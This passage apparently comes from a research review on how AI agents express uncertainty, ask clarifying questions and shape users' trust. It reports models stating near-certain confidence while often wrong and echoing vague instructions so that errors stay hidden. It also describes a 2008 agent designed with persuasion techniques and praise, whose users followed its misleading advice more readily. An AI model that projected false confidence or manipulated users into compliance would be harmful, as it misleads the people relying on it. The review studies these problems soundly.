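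A panel beside the answer lists the targets in order of priority. Selecting one opens a card showing what may be wrong, what evidence would help and a recommended action, such as searching the web, asking another model or leaving the question open. For example, a card for a biography might show that a sentence about a lawyer's career makes separate claims about the city, the firm and the number of firms.

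To test U-Lens, the researchers asked 18 regular users of language models, aged 18 to 26, to check an answer before passing it to a teammate. Each participant had exactly five checks. Participants did the task once with U-Lens and once with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The labels came from the same statistical model that U-Lens used, so any advantage of U-Lens should come mainly from how it organised and explained the doubt.

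| What people did | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on claims without an error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements of the claims checked | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in correct judgements. U-Lens helped people choose which claims to check, but the test does not show that it helped them judge those claims correctly. Better choices are still valuable. If people judged sound and faulty claims equally well, they would have recognised about 3.5 errors per answer with U-Lens (4.87 × 0.725) and about 2 with the labels (3.25 × 0.625).

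People seem to have judged claims for themselves rather than assume that whatever U-Lens marked as doubtful was wrong. Nearly every claim they checked with it contained an error, so someone who called all of them wrong would have been right about 97% of the time. They followed the tool's main recommended action in only 43 of 90 checks. Many said they based their judgements on the evidence they found, and several were wary of relying on a model's assessment.

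Participants' opinions of U-Lens were more favourable than its accuracy results. They rated its overall support 5.7 out of 7, compared with 3.1 for the labels, and reported less mental effort and frustration. Fifteen of the 18 said it reduced their workload. Such ratings are a poor guide to whether people will catch more errors. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) found that people preferred a design that coloured every phrase by its factuality score, and trusted the model more when they used it, even though the researchers had made up the scores by hand.

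The test of U-Lens could not show whether the tool reduces checking overall, because every participant had to use all five checks. Six participants worried that moving from one target to the next broke up their reading or weakened their grasp of the whole answer. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence", which suggests that readers might not check unmarked text. Mei and colleagues do not report how many errors people missed in that text, so it is unclear how far a reader could safely rely on the list of targets.

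## A puzzle partner that is unsure which piece is meant

An unclear request can leave an agent unsure which of several objects a person means. Suppose the car buyer sends an agent listings for two red cars and asks whether "the red one" is worth €9,000. The agent can guess which car she means, state which one it has assumed, admit that it is unsure, or ask her. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied this kind of doubt in a puzzle that a person and an agent solve together. They measured how well the agent's confidence predicted its mistakes, how often it expressed doubt, and what people did when they could see that doubt.

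### Twenty-four similar pieces

In the puzzle, a person acts as the Helper and sees a target pattern made of four pieces. The agent acts as the Worker and chooses from 24 pieces, many of them alike in colour or pattern. The Helper can't see the available pieces and the Worker can't see the target, so they have to solve the puzzle by typing messages to each other. An instruction to place the pink piece may fit several pieces, and the Helper can't tell when it does.

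The conversations came from an earlier experiment by the same team, *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), in which 40 people solved puzzles with GPT-4.1. Half played the Helper and half the Worker. Pairs got fewer puzzles right when the Helper couldn't see the Worker's board. Earlier research on human pairs found that people make up for a hidden board by talking and checking more. The pairs with GPT-4.1 instead asked fewer clarifying questions and made fewer corrections. When one person asked the agent "is that right?", it replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next instruction.

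As the Worker, the agent often reported a placement by repeating the Helper's vague description. In Clark and Brennan's terms, such a reply looks like acceptance but gives almost no evidence of understanding. The Helper learns that the Worker has placed a pink piece, but not whether it was the right one.

### How sure the agent was of its choice

To place a piece, GPT-4.1 writes a command that contains the piece's number. Poelitz and colleagues found that, across 554 placements, the model assigned that number an average probability of 97%, but only 53% of the placements were right.

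They also sent the model the same conversation and board in a separate request, but asked for a probability for each of the 24 pieces instead of a move. They then looked up the probability of the piece the model had placed.

| Source of the confidence figure | Average confidence | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece number in the command | 97% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| The same figure, rescaled | 53% | 0.16 | 0.62 |
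| Separate request | 55% | 0.15 | 0.65 |

The separate request produced far more realistic numbers, but they were hardly better at distinguishing right placements from wrong ones, and the differences in AUROC could all be due to chance. Rescaling the original figures with a single parameter corrected their calibration almost as well. The main practical advantage of the separate request is that it also works with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, whose token probabilities were not available to the researchers.

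A separate request may also avoid a bias that Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) describe in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They showed six open models a question with an answer, presented either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The models' confidence averaged 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the same answer appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked for it. In the puzzle, the separate request didn't include the model's move, so this bias was less likely to arise. Neither experiment tested whether that explains the improvement.

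### Vague instructions and look-alike pieces

To express the agent's doubt as one number, the researchers calculated the entropy of its 24 probabilities. Entropy is zero when one piece has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more pieces:

H = −Σ p × ln p

With two equally likely pieces, the entropy is H = −2 × (0.5 × ln 0.5) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. With four, it is H = −4 × (0.25 × ln 0.25) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. The maximum for 24 pieces is ln 24 ≈ 3.18 nats.

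Entropy rose, as it should, when the instructions became vaguer. The researchers rewrote the instructions at four levels of detail, from one that gave the piece's number, colour and pattern to one that asked only for the next piece. Between the most detailed and the vaguest level, the error rate rose from 0% to 77% and average entropy from 1.29 to 2.77 nats. The newer models also placed no piece much more often as the wording became vaguer.

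Look-alike pieces caused more errors but little more reported uncertainty. The researchers kept the instruction the same and changed the other pieces on offer. The error rate was 19% when no other piece resembled the target and 50% when five did. Across the three models, entropy, a measure of uncertainty, rose by only 0.05 to 0.19 nats at each of the two steps between those boards.

When several pieces looked alike, GPT-4.1 tended to move its top choice to a single look-alike. An agent facing six similar spirals would be expected to divide its probability among them, which would raise the entropy. When GPT-4.1 saw the pieces as images, its top choice changed on 38% of turns, and 79% of those changes led to a similar piece. The new top choice had almost as much probability as the old one. Entropy depends only on the sizes of the probabilities, not on which pieces they belong to, so it is the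 same whether the agent gives 60% to the right spiral or to the wrong one, provided the rest is spread in the same way.

The models probably made some of these errors because they misread the pictures. When the researchers described the pieces in text, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 53% to 66% and GPT-5's from 58% to 72%, but entropy did not fall consistently. A model that mistakes an anticlockwise spiral for a clockwise one may find only one piece that fits the instruction, and there will then be no sign of a problem in its probabilities.

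### Confidence as a conversation goes on

Confidence that is well calibrated for a first answer can become unreliable when the user replies. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions and then tried to persuade it to change its answers. Its calibration error rose by 10 to 20 percentage points on three sets of questions. On one set of trivia questions, it rose from 6% to 26%. The model switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than from wrong to right, and its confidence sometimes rose when it did. Adding a small network trained to estimate confidence from the model's internal state reduced the second-turn calibration error on the trivia questions to 2%.

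An agent can be overconfident even when the replies it gets are helpful. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), models guessed a city from clues that arrived one at a time, such as its continent and climate. Many cities fit the early clues, so confidence should start low and rise. Llama 3.1 8B was right on about 15% of its guesses, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 75 points. The gap fell to 35 points, which is still large, when the researchers instead measured the probability the model gave to the claim that the clues left only one possible answer. A puzzle partner similarly needs to check whether an instruction leaves only one possible piece, because several pieces can fit it equally well.

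Larger and newer models don't remove the problem. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that two leading models gave better probabilities than its human tester on multiple-choice questions, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reported an average confidence of 98% in a chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%, so a user couldn't have told from their stated confidence which model was more accurate.

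Errors in a model's confidence can be much larger on difficult problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model was highly overconfident, although it tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it did settle. These three tests did not involve conversation, so they don't show whether the newer models' confidence would hold up after a user's reply.

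### How often the agent asked

Poelitz and colleagues tested whether models acted on their doubt by giving three models about 550 of the recorded instructions, one at a time, each with the conversation up to that point. The table shows how often each model asked for clarification or expressed doubt instead of placing a piece.

| | Pieces shown as images | Pieces described in text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 1.6% |
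| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 8.8% |

Nearly all of these replies were specific questions about the ambiguous piece, and general hedges made up less than 1% of turns for every model. GPT-5.5 asked less often than the older GPT-5. It was also more accurate with images, so it had somewhat less need to ask, but about a third of its placements were still wrong.

GPT-5's questions were at least partly well aimed. With images, GPT-5 asked on 22% of the turns where the original Worker had chosen the wrong piece and on 11% of those where the Worker had chosen the right one. With text descriptions, the two rates did not reliably differ. The other two models asked too rarely for the researchers to tell whether their questions were well aimed.

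Explicitly telling a model to ask when unsure doesn't guarantee good questions. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, where models picked one of three colour grids from a person's description. GPT-5-mini asked questions about 13% of items. These tended to be harder, since without the option of asking it had got 71% of them right, compared with 91% overall. Yet it had also given the same answer almost every time the researchers repeated one of these items, which would normally suggest high confidence.

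Asking more often did not indicate better judgement. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, asked questions on 24% of items, but only 42% of its questions were relevant to the task. When a researcher answered them, the model's accuracy on those items did not improve.

The same pattern appears with factual questions that leave out what they are about. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, took 142 questions and removed the main name or object from each. A question about which tribe Geronimo led, for example, became one about which tribe "this chief" led. Five open models asked for the missing information 34% of the time and otherwise answered. Of the answers they gave, 52% were wrong, compared with 39% when the question was complete. Wrong answers to the incomplete questions contained a hedge 27% of the time, not significantly more than wrong answers to the complete ones (22%).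 The wording therefore gave readers little sign that the model had guessed what the question was about.

### Five versions of the same placement

Poelitz and colleagues then tested what people would do with better information from the Worker. They recruited 210 people in the UK and showed them recorded conversations, each stopped at one of the Worker's placements. Participants could see the target pattern, as the Helper had, and rated how likely it was that the Worker had chosen the right piece and how confident the Worker sounded. They also chose whether to accept the placement, have it changed, ask the Worker to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction.

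Each person saw one of five versions:

- The original version had the Worker's own message and a hidden board.
- The described version added a precise description of the piece the Worker had placed.
- The hedged version added the description and, on some wrong placements, an expression of doubt.
- The visible-board version had the original message but showed the Worker's board.
- The self-hedged version added the description and placed the same expression of doubt according to the agent's own entropy.

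About 36% of the rated placements were right. The counts below apply each group's acceptance rates to 100 placements, of which 36 are right and 64 wrong.

| | Accepts correct placements | Accepts wrong placements | Difference | Correct ones accepted, of 36 | Wrong ones accepted, of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% | 1 point | 28 | 50 |
| Described | 79% | 57% | 22 points | 28 | 37 |
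| Hedged | 74% | 36% | 37 points | 27 | 23 |
| Visible board | 65% | 30% | 35 points | 23 | 19 |
| Self-hedged | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 22 | 32 |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong placements equally often. They also rated the Worker's apparent confidence at 86 out of 100, although the Worker was wrong nearly two-thirds of the time.

A precise description prevented 13 of those 50 mistaken acceptances, and people accepted as many correct placements as before. The Helper knows which piece the pattern needs, so they can spot the error at once when the Worker says it has placed an anticlockwise spiral. This works even when the agent has not detected that it might be wrong. Similarly, if the car buyer meant the hatchback and the agent replied that "the red estate from 2019" was fairly priced, she would notice the mix-up. The descriptions in the experiment were accurate,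 but an agent that misread a piece could repeat the mistake in its description.

Adding hedges prevented another 14 mistaken acceptances but also one or two correct ones. The evidence for this further gain is weaker because the drop in wrong acceptances only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and the improvement in the difference between the two rates was significant only under the more lenient of two corrections for multiple tests. With both the description and the hedges, people judged placements about as well as those who could see the board.

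Even then, 23 of the roughly 50 placements that people accepted would be wrong. With a Worker this unreliable, someone who challenged every placement would catch all 64 errors but also question 36 correct placements. People in the hedged group would catch 41 errors and question about 9 correct placements. Which is better depends on how much trouble a challenge causes. The experiment could not measure this because participants' choices did not change the recorded conversation. Participants also said only what they would do with someone else's partner, and they might behave differently with their own.

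### Hedges placed by people who knew the answer

The researchers knew which piece each Helper had meant. They put hedges on about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones, so every hedge marked a real error. An agent can't follow this rule, because it would have to know which of its placements were wrong, and then it shouldn't make them. The 36% figure therefore shows what hedges could achieve if they appeared only on errors, which no current agent can ensure.

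The self-hedged version is closer to what a developer could build. It added a hedge whenever the agent's entropy was above 1.34 nats, a threshold that made hedges about as common as wrong placements in the original conversations. Of the 42 hedged placements, 29 (69%) were wrong. But about 64% of all the rated placements were wrong, so hedging at random would have done almost as well. On the turns used in this study, the agent's stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.50, compared with 0.65 on the full set.

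The threshold itself helps to explain the poor aim. If two pieces are equally likely, the agent has a 50% chance of being wrong, but the entropy is only 0.69 and the rule adds no hedge. Now suppose the agent gives 70% to one piece and divides the remaining 30% equally among the other 23. The entropy is

−0.7 × ln 0.7 − 0.3 × ln (0.3 ÷ 23) ≈ 1.55,

so the rule adds a hedge even though the agent is more likely to be right. Entropy measures how widely the doubt is spread, whereas the Helper needs to know how likely this piece is to be wrong. In the test of vague wording, average entropy was already 1.29 when the instruction gave the piece's number and the agent made no errors.

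People seem to have taken the misplaced hedges seriously. They accepted right placements 49% of the time when these were hedged, compared with 87% when they saw only the description. They doubted these placements even though they could check them against the description. Hedging lowered acceptance of wrong placements less, from 57% to 41%. People accepted wrong placements without a hedge slightly more often than with the description alone, 62% compared with 56%, perhaps because the missing hedge made them look safe. These comparisons are based on small numbers of placements, and the drop for wrong placements could be due to chance.

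The entropy-based hedges were clearly worse than the researchers' hedges. They may also have been worse than no hedges, since the two acceptance rates differed by 10 points with them and by 22 points with the description alone, but that drop was not statistically significant. Randomly placed hedges had helped people with medical questions, who could look up the answers. The puzzle participants had no other source to consult, so a hedge could only make them more doubtful.

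Poelitz and colleagues suggest that an agent deciding when to express doubt should consider more than entropy. It should also use signals such as the gap between its leading candidates, the vagueness of the instruction and the presence of similar pieces. By measuring the gap between the top two, the agent would detect the 50–50 case that the entropy rule misses. It would still miss errors in which it is sure of the wrong spiral, so it would also need to check directly for similar pieces.

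*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) takes a related approach to questions. Its system handles requests about objects in a shop, such as the size of a jacket when several are on display. It keeps a list of the objects that still fit after each reply, and a separate component chooses between asking and answering. The system gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question. A guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. If one question would identify the object, asking it and then answering correctly scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so asking is better than guessing whenever p is below 0.95.

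The system came closer to the ideal number of questions than two common training methods did. Its task was easier than the puzzle Worker's, because it received a list of the possible objects and a simulated user who always answered correctly. The penalty of 0.1 also doesn't account for any effect on the person, who may check the final answer less closely after answering questions.

### Better decisions that felt less smooth

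After judging the placements, participants rated how smooth the interaction had been from 1 to 5. The original version scored highest, at 4.1, and people who saw it also agreed most that the pair were on the same page. The described version scored 3.4, both hedged versions scored 3.3, and the visible board scored 3.0. The two versions that best helped people tell right placements from wrong ones therefore felt less smooth than the version that gave no help.

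The visible-board version had no hedges and used the same messages as the original, yet it felt the least smooth, so interruptions from hedges can't fully explain the ratings. More likely, people who could see the board realised how badly the pair were doing. About two-thirds of the placements were wrong, so a low rating was fair, and the original version scored well because people couldn't see the mistakes. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

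A rough interaction doesn't guarantee good decisions either. The two hedged versions felt almost equally smooth, but people were much better at judging placements when the researchers had chosen where the agent hedged. A developer could not have used smoothness ratings to tell which hedges were in the right places.

People can also misjudge their own performance when a system removes interruptions. *When Friction Helps* (2026) studied a blockchain game in which players either confirmed their moves or played without confirmation. They strongly preferred playing without it and believed they performed better that way, but an AI evaluator scored the quality of their moves at 0.65 without confirmation and 0.70 with it. The game involved no advice from an agent, but it shows the same gap between how well an interaction seems to go and how good the decisions are. If a developer had chosen among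 the five puzzle versions by asking users which felt smoothest, the developer would have picked the one in which users accepted 78% of the errors.

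## An assistant that asks questions before it answers

An agent asks a clarifying question to fill a gap in a request before it answers or acts. Like a hedge, the question signals that the agent is unsure, but it also shows what the agent is unsure about and lets the person resolve the doubt. For example, the agent that was 53% sure about the €9,000 car could have asked who was selling it.

### When a question is worth its cost

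A basic rule in decision theory is that an agent should ask a question if the loss it expects to avoid is greater than the cost of asking. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an agent has misread a client's request. A misreading would lead to £50 of rework, and a question would take £2 of the client's time. If the agent acts at once, its expected loss is 0.20 × £50 = £10. A question that settles the matter avoids that loss for £2, a net gain of £8. With these figures, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a misreading is above 4% (£2 ÷ £50).

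The rule predates language models. In 1999, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied it to LookOut, a program that read a user's emails and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut opened the calendar if the probability was above one threshold, did nothing if it was below a lower one, and asked the user if it was in between. The thresholds depended on the downsides of each option, so an agent like this should require a higher probability before acting when the user is deep in other work.

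In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapted the rule to language models. Their agent estimates how good its best action would be after each possible reply, averages these values, and subtracts the value of its best action now. It asks only if the result outweighs the burden of asking. A reply has value only if it could change what the agent does, so low confidence alone is not a reason to ask. Without asking whether the car's seller is a dealer or a private seller, the agent would answer "fair" and be right about 53% of the time. If it asked, it would answer "fair" for a dealer (95% right) and "not fair" for a private seller (90% right). Since the two are equally likely, it would be right 92.5% of the time. But if a private seller's price were 80% likely to be fair, the agent would answer "fair" either way, and asking would not make it more accurate.

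Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, distinguish three effects of a question: it interrupts the person, takes time to answer and delays the agent. An agent that can do other work while it waits loses little, so it may do better to ask early. When several agents share one person, each question can also hold up the others. In simulations with three or four tasks, a method that took this into account cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask. Wang and colleagues assume that the person's answers are always correct.

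Sometimes it is better to act and let the user correct the result. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds this option to the rule. If the client would spot a misreading at once and could correct it for £5, acting would have an expected cost of 0.20 × £5 = £1, and the £2 question would not be worth asking. On simulated household tasks, the paper's agent satisfied 56% to 59% of users' unstated preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The users in these tests were also language models, and they reliably answered questions, which real users might not.

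Current models are more likely to ask too little than too much. The puzzle partner seldom asked which piece was meant. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test of ten models that found the same bias, which grew worse as conversations went on. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models generally asked less when they were set to reason longer.

### How people decide whether to ask

People seem to follow something like the basic rule. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) gave 125 people short scenes, such as one in which a customer asks a bartender what drinks there are. The bartender could list everything, list only the soft drinks or only the cocktails, or ask what the customer wanted. The researchers varied the number of drinks and how clear it was which kind the customer would prefer.

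With a long list, people asked more often when the customer's preference was unclear. With a short list, uncertainty did not clearly change how often they asked, and they dealt with it by listing everything.

The researchers explain this with expected regret, which is how much worse off a person expects to be by acting now than by acting with full information. In their model, a suitable partial list is worth 1, an unsuitable one is worth 0, and a full list is worth 1 minus the effort of reciting it. The expected regret of the best available answer is then either the chance of guessing wrong or the effort of reciting the full list, whichever is smaller. The table uses the values the researchers estimated from people's choices.

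| | Chance of guessing wrong | Effort of full list | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long list, preference unclear | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Long list, preference fairly clear | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Short list, preference unclear | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Short list, preference fairly clear | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

In the fitted model, a question becomes more likely than not when expected regret passes about 0.18, which happens only in the top row.

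A second experiment, with 120 people, used requests for action. In one scene, a friend asks for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. In higher-stakes scenes, a mistake could mean breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. People rated how likely they were to respond in each of several ways, from 0 to 100. Ratings for asking a question were about 20 points higher when the request was ambiguous, whether there were two options or three. Higher stakes raised them by only about 4 points, so people's readiness to ask depended much more on whether the request was ambiguous than on how serious a mistake would be.

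Neither experiment varied the drawbacks of asking, so they test only one side of the rule. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that asking can also have social drawbacks, such as making the asker look incompetent in front of a superior.

### Smart locks, hotels and two questions

The calculations so far treat a question as a way for the agent to get information. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking one also changes how people treat the answer that follows. Its 180 participants each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as planning a trip to New York or choosing a smart lock. The assistant asked half of them two questions before it answered, and answered the rest straight away.

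Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a stated requirement with an unstated preference. For example, the smart lock had to be installed within a week, but the request left open whether the user wanted to fit it themselves, which the assistant could ask about. The assistant asked about two of the three parts, and its answer always followed the preferences people gave.

Each participant received one sound answer and two that each broke one requirement. One faulty answer recommended fitting the lock yourself with a bracket that would take two weeks to arrive. Another suggested a New York hotel at $339 plus a compulsory $45 fee, a total of $384, when the limit was $360. Participants could find these faults by comparing the answer with the list of requirements. They then either accepted the answer unchanged or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote a request to the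 assistant.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time reading the answer | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Time evaluating it | 81.0 s | 60.4 s |
| Sound answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Difference in acceptance | 22 points | 24 points |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

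The researchers did not test the difference in acceptance, which is calculated here from their figures. All the other differences between the groups in the table are statistically significant. The difference in acceptance barely changed between the groups, so the questions made people more willing to accept answers in general without helping them tell sound ones from faulty ones. Ratings of trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups. A developer who tracked only trust and satisfaction would have seen no sign that people were accepting more faulty answers.

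Some of the extra acceptance was a real benefit. Without questions, the assistant's guesses about people's preferences were random, and people asked for a change as a matter of taste in 19% of cases, compared with 11% when they had answered questions. These requests also complicate the figures for faulty answers, because someone who asked for a different hotel style counted as rejecting the answer even if they had missed the fault. By a stricter measure, people's requests named the fault for 38% of faulty answers without questions and 30% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

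### Why people missed faults in the topics they had discussed

Better evidence comes from within the group that answered questions. Each of the 18 faults appeared equally often in parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about and in parts it hadn't, so differences in how hard the faults were to spot can't explain the result.

| | No questions | Questions, but not on this topic | Question on this topic |
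|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the faulty paragraph | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Named the fault | 38% | 37% | 23% |
| Accepted the whole answer unchanged | 39% | 43% | 60% |

The additional misses among people who had answered the assistant's questions were almost all on the topics they had discussed with it. On other topics, they did about as well as people who had answered no questions.

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is grounding. When the assistant asks who will fit the lock and then recommends that the user fit it, the user has good evidence that the assistant understood, and may treat installation as settled. But the exchange was only about who would do the work, and provided no evidence that the bracket would arrive in time.

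The other explanation is personalisation. A paragraph that follows the user's own choice looks like a considered response to their needs, so they may read it less closely. Paragraphs on topics the assistant had not raised followed a randomly chosen option, so they could look less suitable even without the fault. Under both explanations, people would miss more faults in the topics they had discussed, so the experiment can't separate the two. A further study could do so by learning people's preferences from an earlier survey and giving everyone personalised answers, but having only half of them answer questions in the conversation.

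Familiarity may explain some of the faster reading, because people had already thought about two of the three topics, but it doesn't as easily explain why they felt less need to double-check. In the medical experiment, marks on an answer's reasoning had a similar effect, and people opened fewer links.

People sometimes accepted a faulty paragraph even when they had noticed the fault. At the end, the researchers explained each fault and asked whether people had noticed it. People had accepted the paragraph in 24% of the cases where they said they had noticed the fault, and in 90% of those where they said they had only suspected something was wrong. They answered after hearing the explanation, so hindsight may have affected their answers, but the results suggest that people seldom acted on a vague suspicion.

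The experiment probably understates how many errors people miss in practice, because the researchers chose faults that people had a fair chance of finding. In a pilot with 21 people, six found the broken requirement and only one found a factual error that contradicted a source. But nobody had to use the lock or pay for the hotel, and people might check more carefully when they do.

### The cost missing from the rule

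Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that, before counting its cost, a question can't make the expected outcome worse. The proof assumes that questions change only what the agent knows and leave the value of each action the same. The results of Zheng and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption. If people check an answer less after a question, the same answer with the same error in it does more harm. The rule therefore needs another term:

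Net value of asking = (chance of misreading × its cost) − cost of the question − (chance of another error × extra chance that the user misses it × its cost)

In the example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent's work contains another error on the topic of the question, which would also cost £50. If asking raises the chance of missing that error by 15 percentage points, the gap between the 72% and 57% of faulty paragraphs that people accepted, the new term is 0.10 × 0.15 × £50 = £0.75. The net value of asking falls from £8 to £7.25, so the agent should still ask.

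The decision changes when the question was barely worthwhile to begin with, or when the other error would be much more expensive.

| Chance of misreading | Cost of the other error | Net value, basic rule | Net value with the new term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | £50 | £8.00 | £7.25 |
| 5% | £50 | £0.50 | −£0.25 |
| 20% | £1,000 | £8.00 | −£7.00 |

An agent can still ask instead of guessing when the stakes are high, as in the bottom row, but something has to replace the checking that the user no longer does. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the system could more thoroughly check the parts of an answer that follow from a question. If that cut the chance of another error from 10% to 2%, the new term in the bottom row would fall from £15 to £3, and asking would be worth £5.

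These figures are only illustrative. The 15 points come from one experiment with planted errors, and the extra term leaves out a benefit. People who had answered the assistant's questions spent about 46 seconds less on each of its answers, which saves time when the answer is sound.

The same results weaken the case for acting first and relying on corrections. A misreading costs only £5 if the user notices it, but people named 38% of the faults even when the assistant had asked nothing. If the client caught misreadings at that rate and paid £50 for each of the rest, acting at once would cost 0.20 × (0.38 × £5 + 0.62 × £50) ≈ £6.60 on average, and the £2 question would be worthwhile again. Users may find it easier to notice that an agent has misunderstood them than that it has broken a requirement, so the true average cost could be lower.

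### An agent that speaks only when it helps

Frequent questions also interrupt people. *From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for household tasks that treats sending a message as one action among others. To find a cupcake, for example, it can search the living room or ask its partner. It scores each action by multiplying the chance that the assumption behind it is true by the progress the action would then make, and subtracting the effort the action takes.

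Twelve people worked with three versions of this agent in a simulated home. One version sent a message only when that option scored best, one never sent messages, and one had to send a message before every physical action.

| | Average steps to finish |
|---|---|
| Messages when useful | 72.4 |
| No messages | 75.7 |
| A message before every action | 114.3 |

The constant messages were bound to slow the work, because each one used up a step. Participants complained that the messages broke their concentration, and rated the agent that sent them significantly less useful and less efficient than the selective one. The silent agent was almost as fast as the selective one, but people trusted it significantly less and thought its actions fitted their intentions less well. Several said they couldn't tell what it was doing. In this task, talking selectively seems to have improved people's opinion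 of the agent more than the speed of the work.

With 12 participants, the small difference in steps between the selective and silent agents could easily be due to chance. The study also doesn't show that the selective agent chose the right moments to speak, which would require comparing it with an agent that sends the same number of messages at random times. Because the selective agent's messages could also share information or give instructions, the results are about communication in general rather than questions.

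### Questions about what the person still needs to know

An agent can also ask about the user's uncertainty instead of presenting its own. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, tested an assistant called SERA with people choosing between two options. Participants uncovered facts about each option one at a time and decided when to stop. SERA summarised the notes they had typed, then asked about their priorities or what they still needed to find out. It never recommended an option.

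The summaries were either gist, which gave the overall meaning, such as which option looked better on what mattered most, or verbatim, which kept the details. The researchers ran two studies with 54 people each. The first used realistic choices, such as renting a flat, and the second used invented ones, with points deducted for every fact.

In the second study, people chose the better option more often with SERA than without it. The benefit was greatest when important and trivial facts came in random order, which left people with no pattern for deciding when to stop. Gist and verbatim summaries led to about the same accuracy overall, though gist summaries had an advantage when the order was random. People also felt more confident with gist summaries.

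Quan and Chin suggest that gist summaries help people avoid searching for too long, but the evidence for this is weak. No difference in stopping was significant in either study. In the second, 44% of people with gist summaries and 42% of those with verbatim ones stopped within the range the researchers considered best.

People with SERA looked at more facts than people without it, an estimated nine or so more per choice in the second study. But people examined the answer less after the questions about locks and hotels. The type of question may explain some of this difference. Asking who will fit the lock settles that detail, whereas asking what someone still needs to know directs them to missing information. However, SERA also gave no advice that people could accept without checking, and the studies did not test its questions apart from its summaries. A direct test of question type would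 have the smart-lock assistant ask users, after its answer, which of their requirements they had not yet checked.

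## Persuasion, appearance and other factors that shape the interaction

Clarifying questions made people more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it was sound. Other features of an agent can have the same effect, including how it argues, how it moves and what kinds of mistakes it makes. Some designers have deliberately used such features to get people to agree.

### An agent built to persuade

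In *Social Psychology of Persuasion Applied to Human–Agent Interaction*, Liu, Helfenstein and Wahlstedt (2008) worried that people would ignore good advice from an agent they didn't trust, so they gave a decision support agent some of the techniques human persuaders use.

Their 30 participants managed the files of an online learning system. A new version of a file arrived every ten seconds for 12 minutes, making 72 updates per person, and participants had 30 seconds to decide whether to replace their copy with it. They were supposed to compare the two versions on date, size, rating and cost, and accept the new one if it was better on more of these attributes than it was worse on.

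Ten people worked alone, and ten had an agent that only gave suggestions. The other ten had an agent called Elina, which had a woman's face and gave reasons for its suggestions. It used phrases such as "most safe" and "ideal choice", and when people pressed a button marked "Do as agent says", it replied "Good. Well done!" Both agents were always right for the first and last 24 updates. For the middle 24, they based their suggestions on date alone, so eight were wrong.

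In the first third, people with Elina made significantly more correct decisions than people working alone, but people with the plain agent did not. When the advice got worse, the combined accuracy of the two agent groups fell to about the level of people working alone, and it recovered when the advice improved. People with Elina were more likely to press "Do as agent says" when the suggestion was misleading. They were still more accurate than people with the plain agent over the whole session, but the difference was significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that any real difference would favour Elina.

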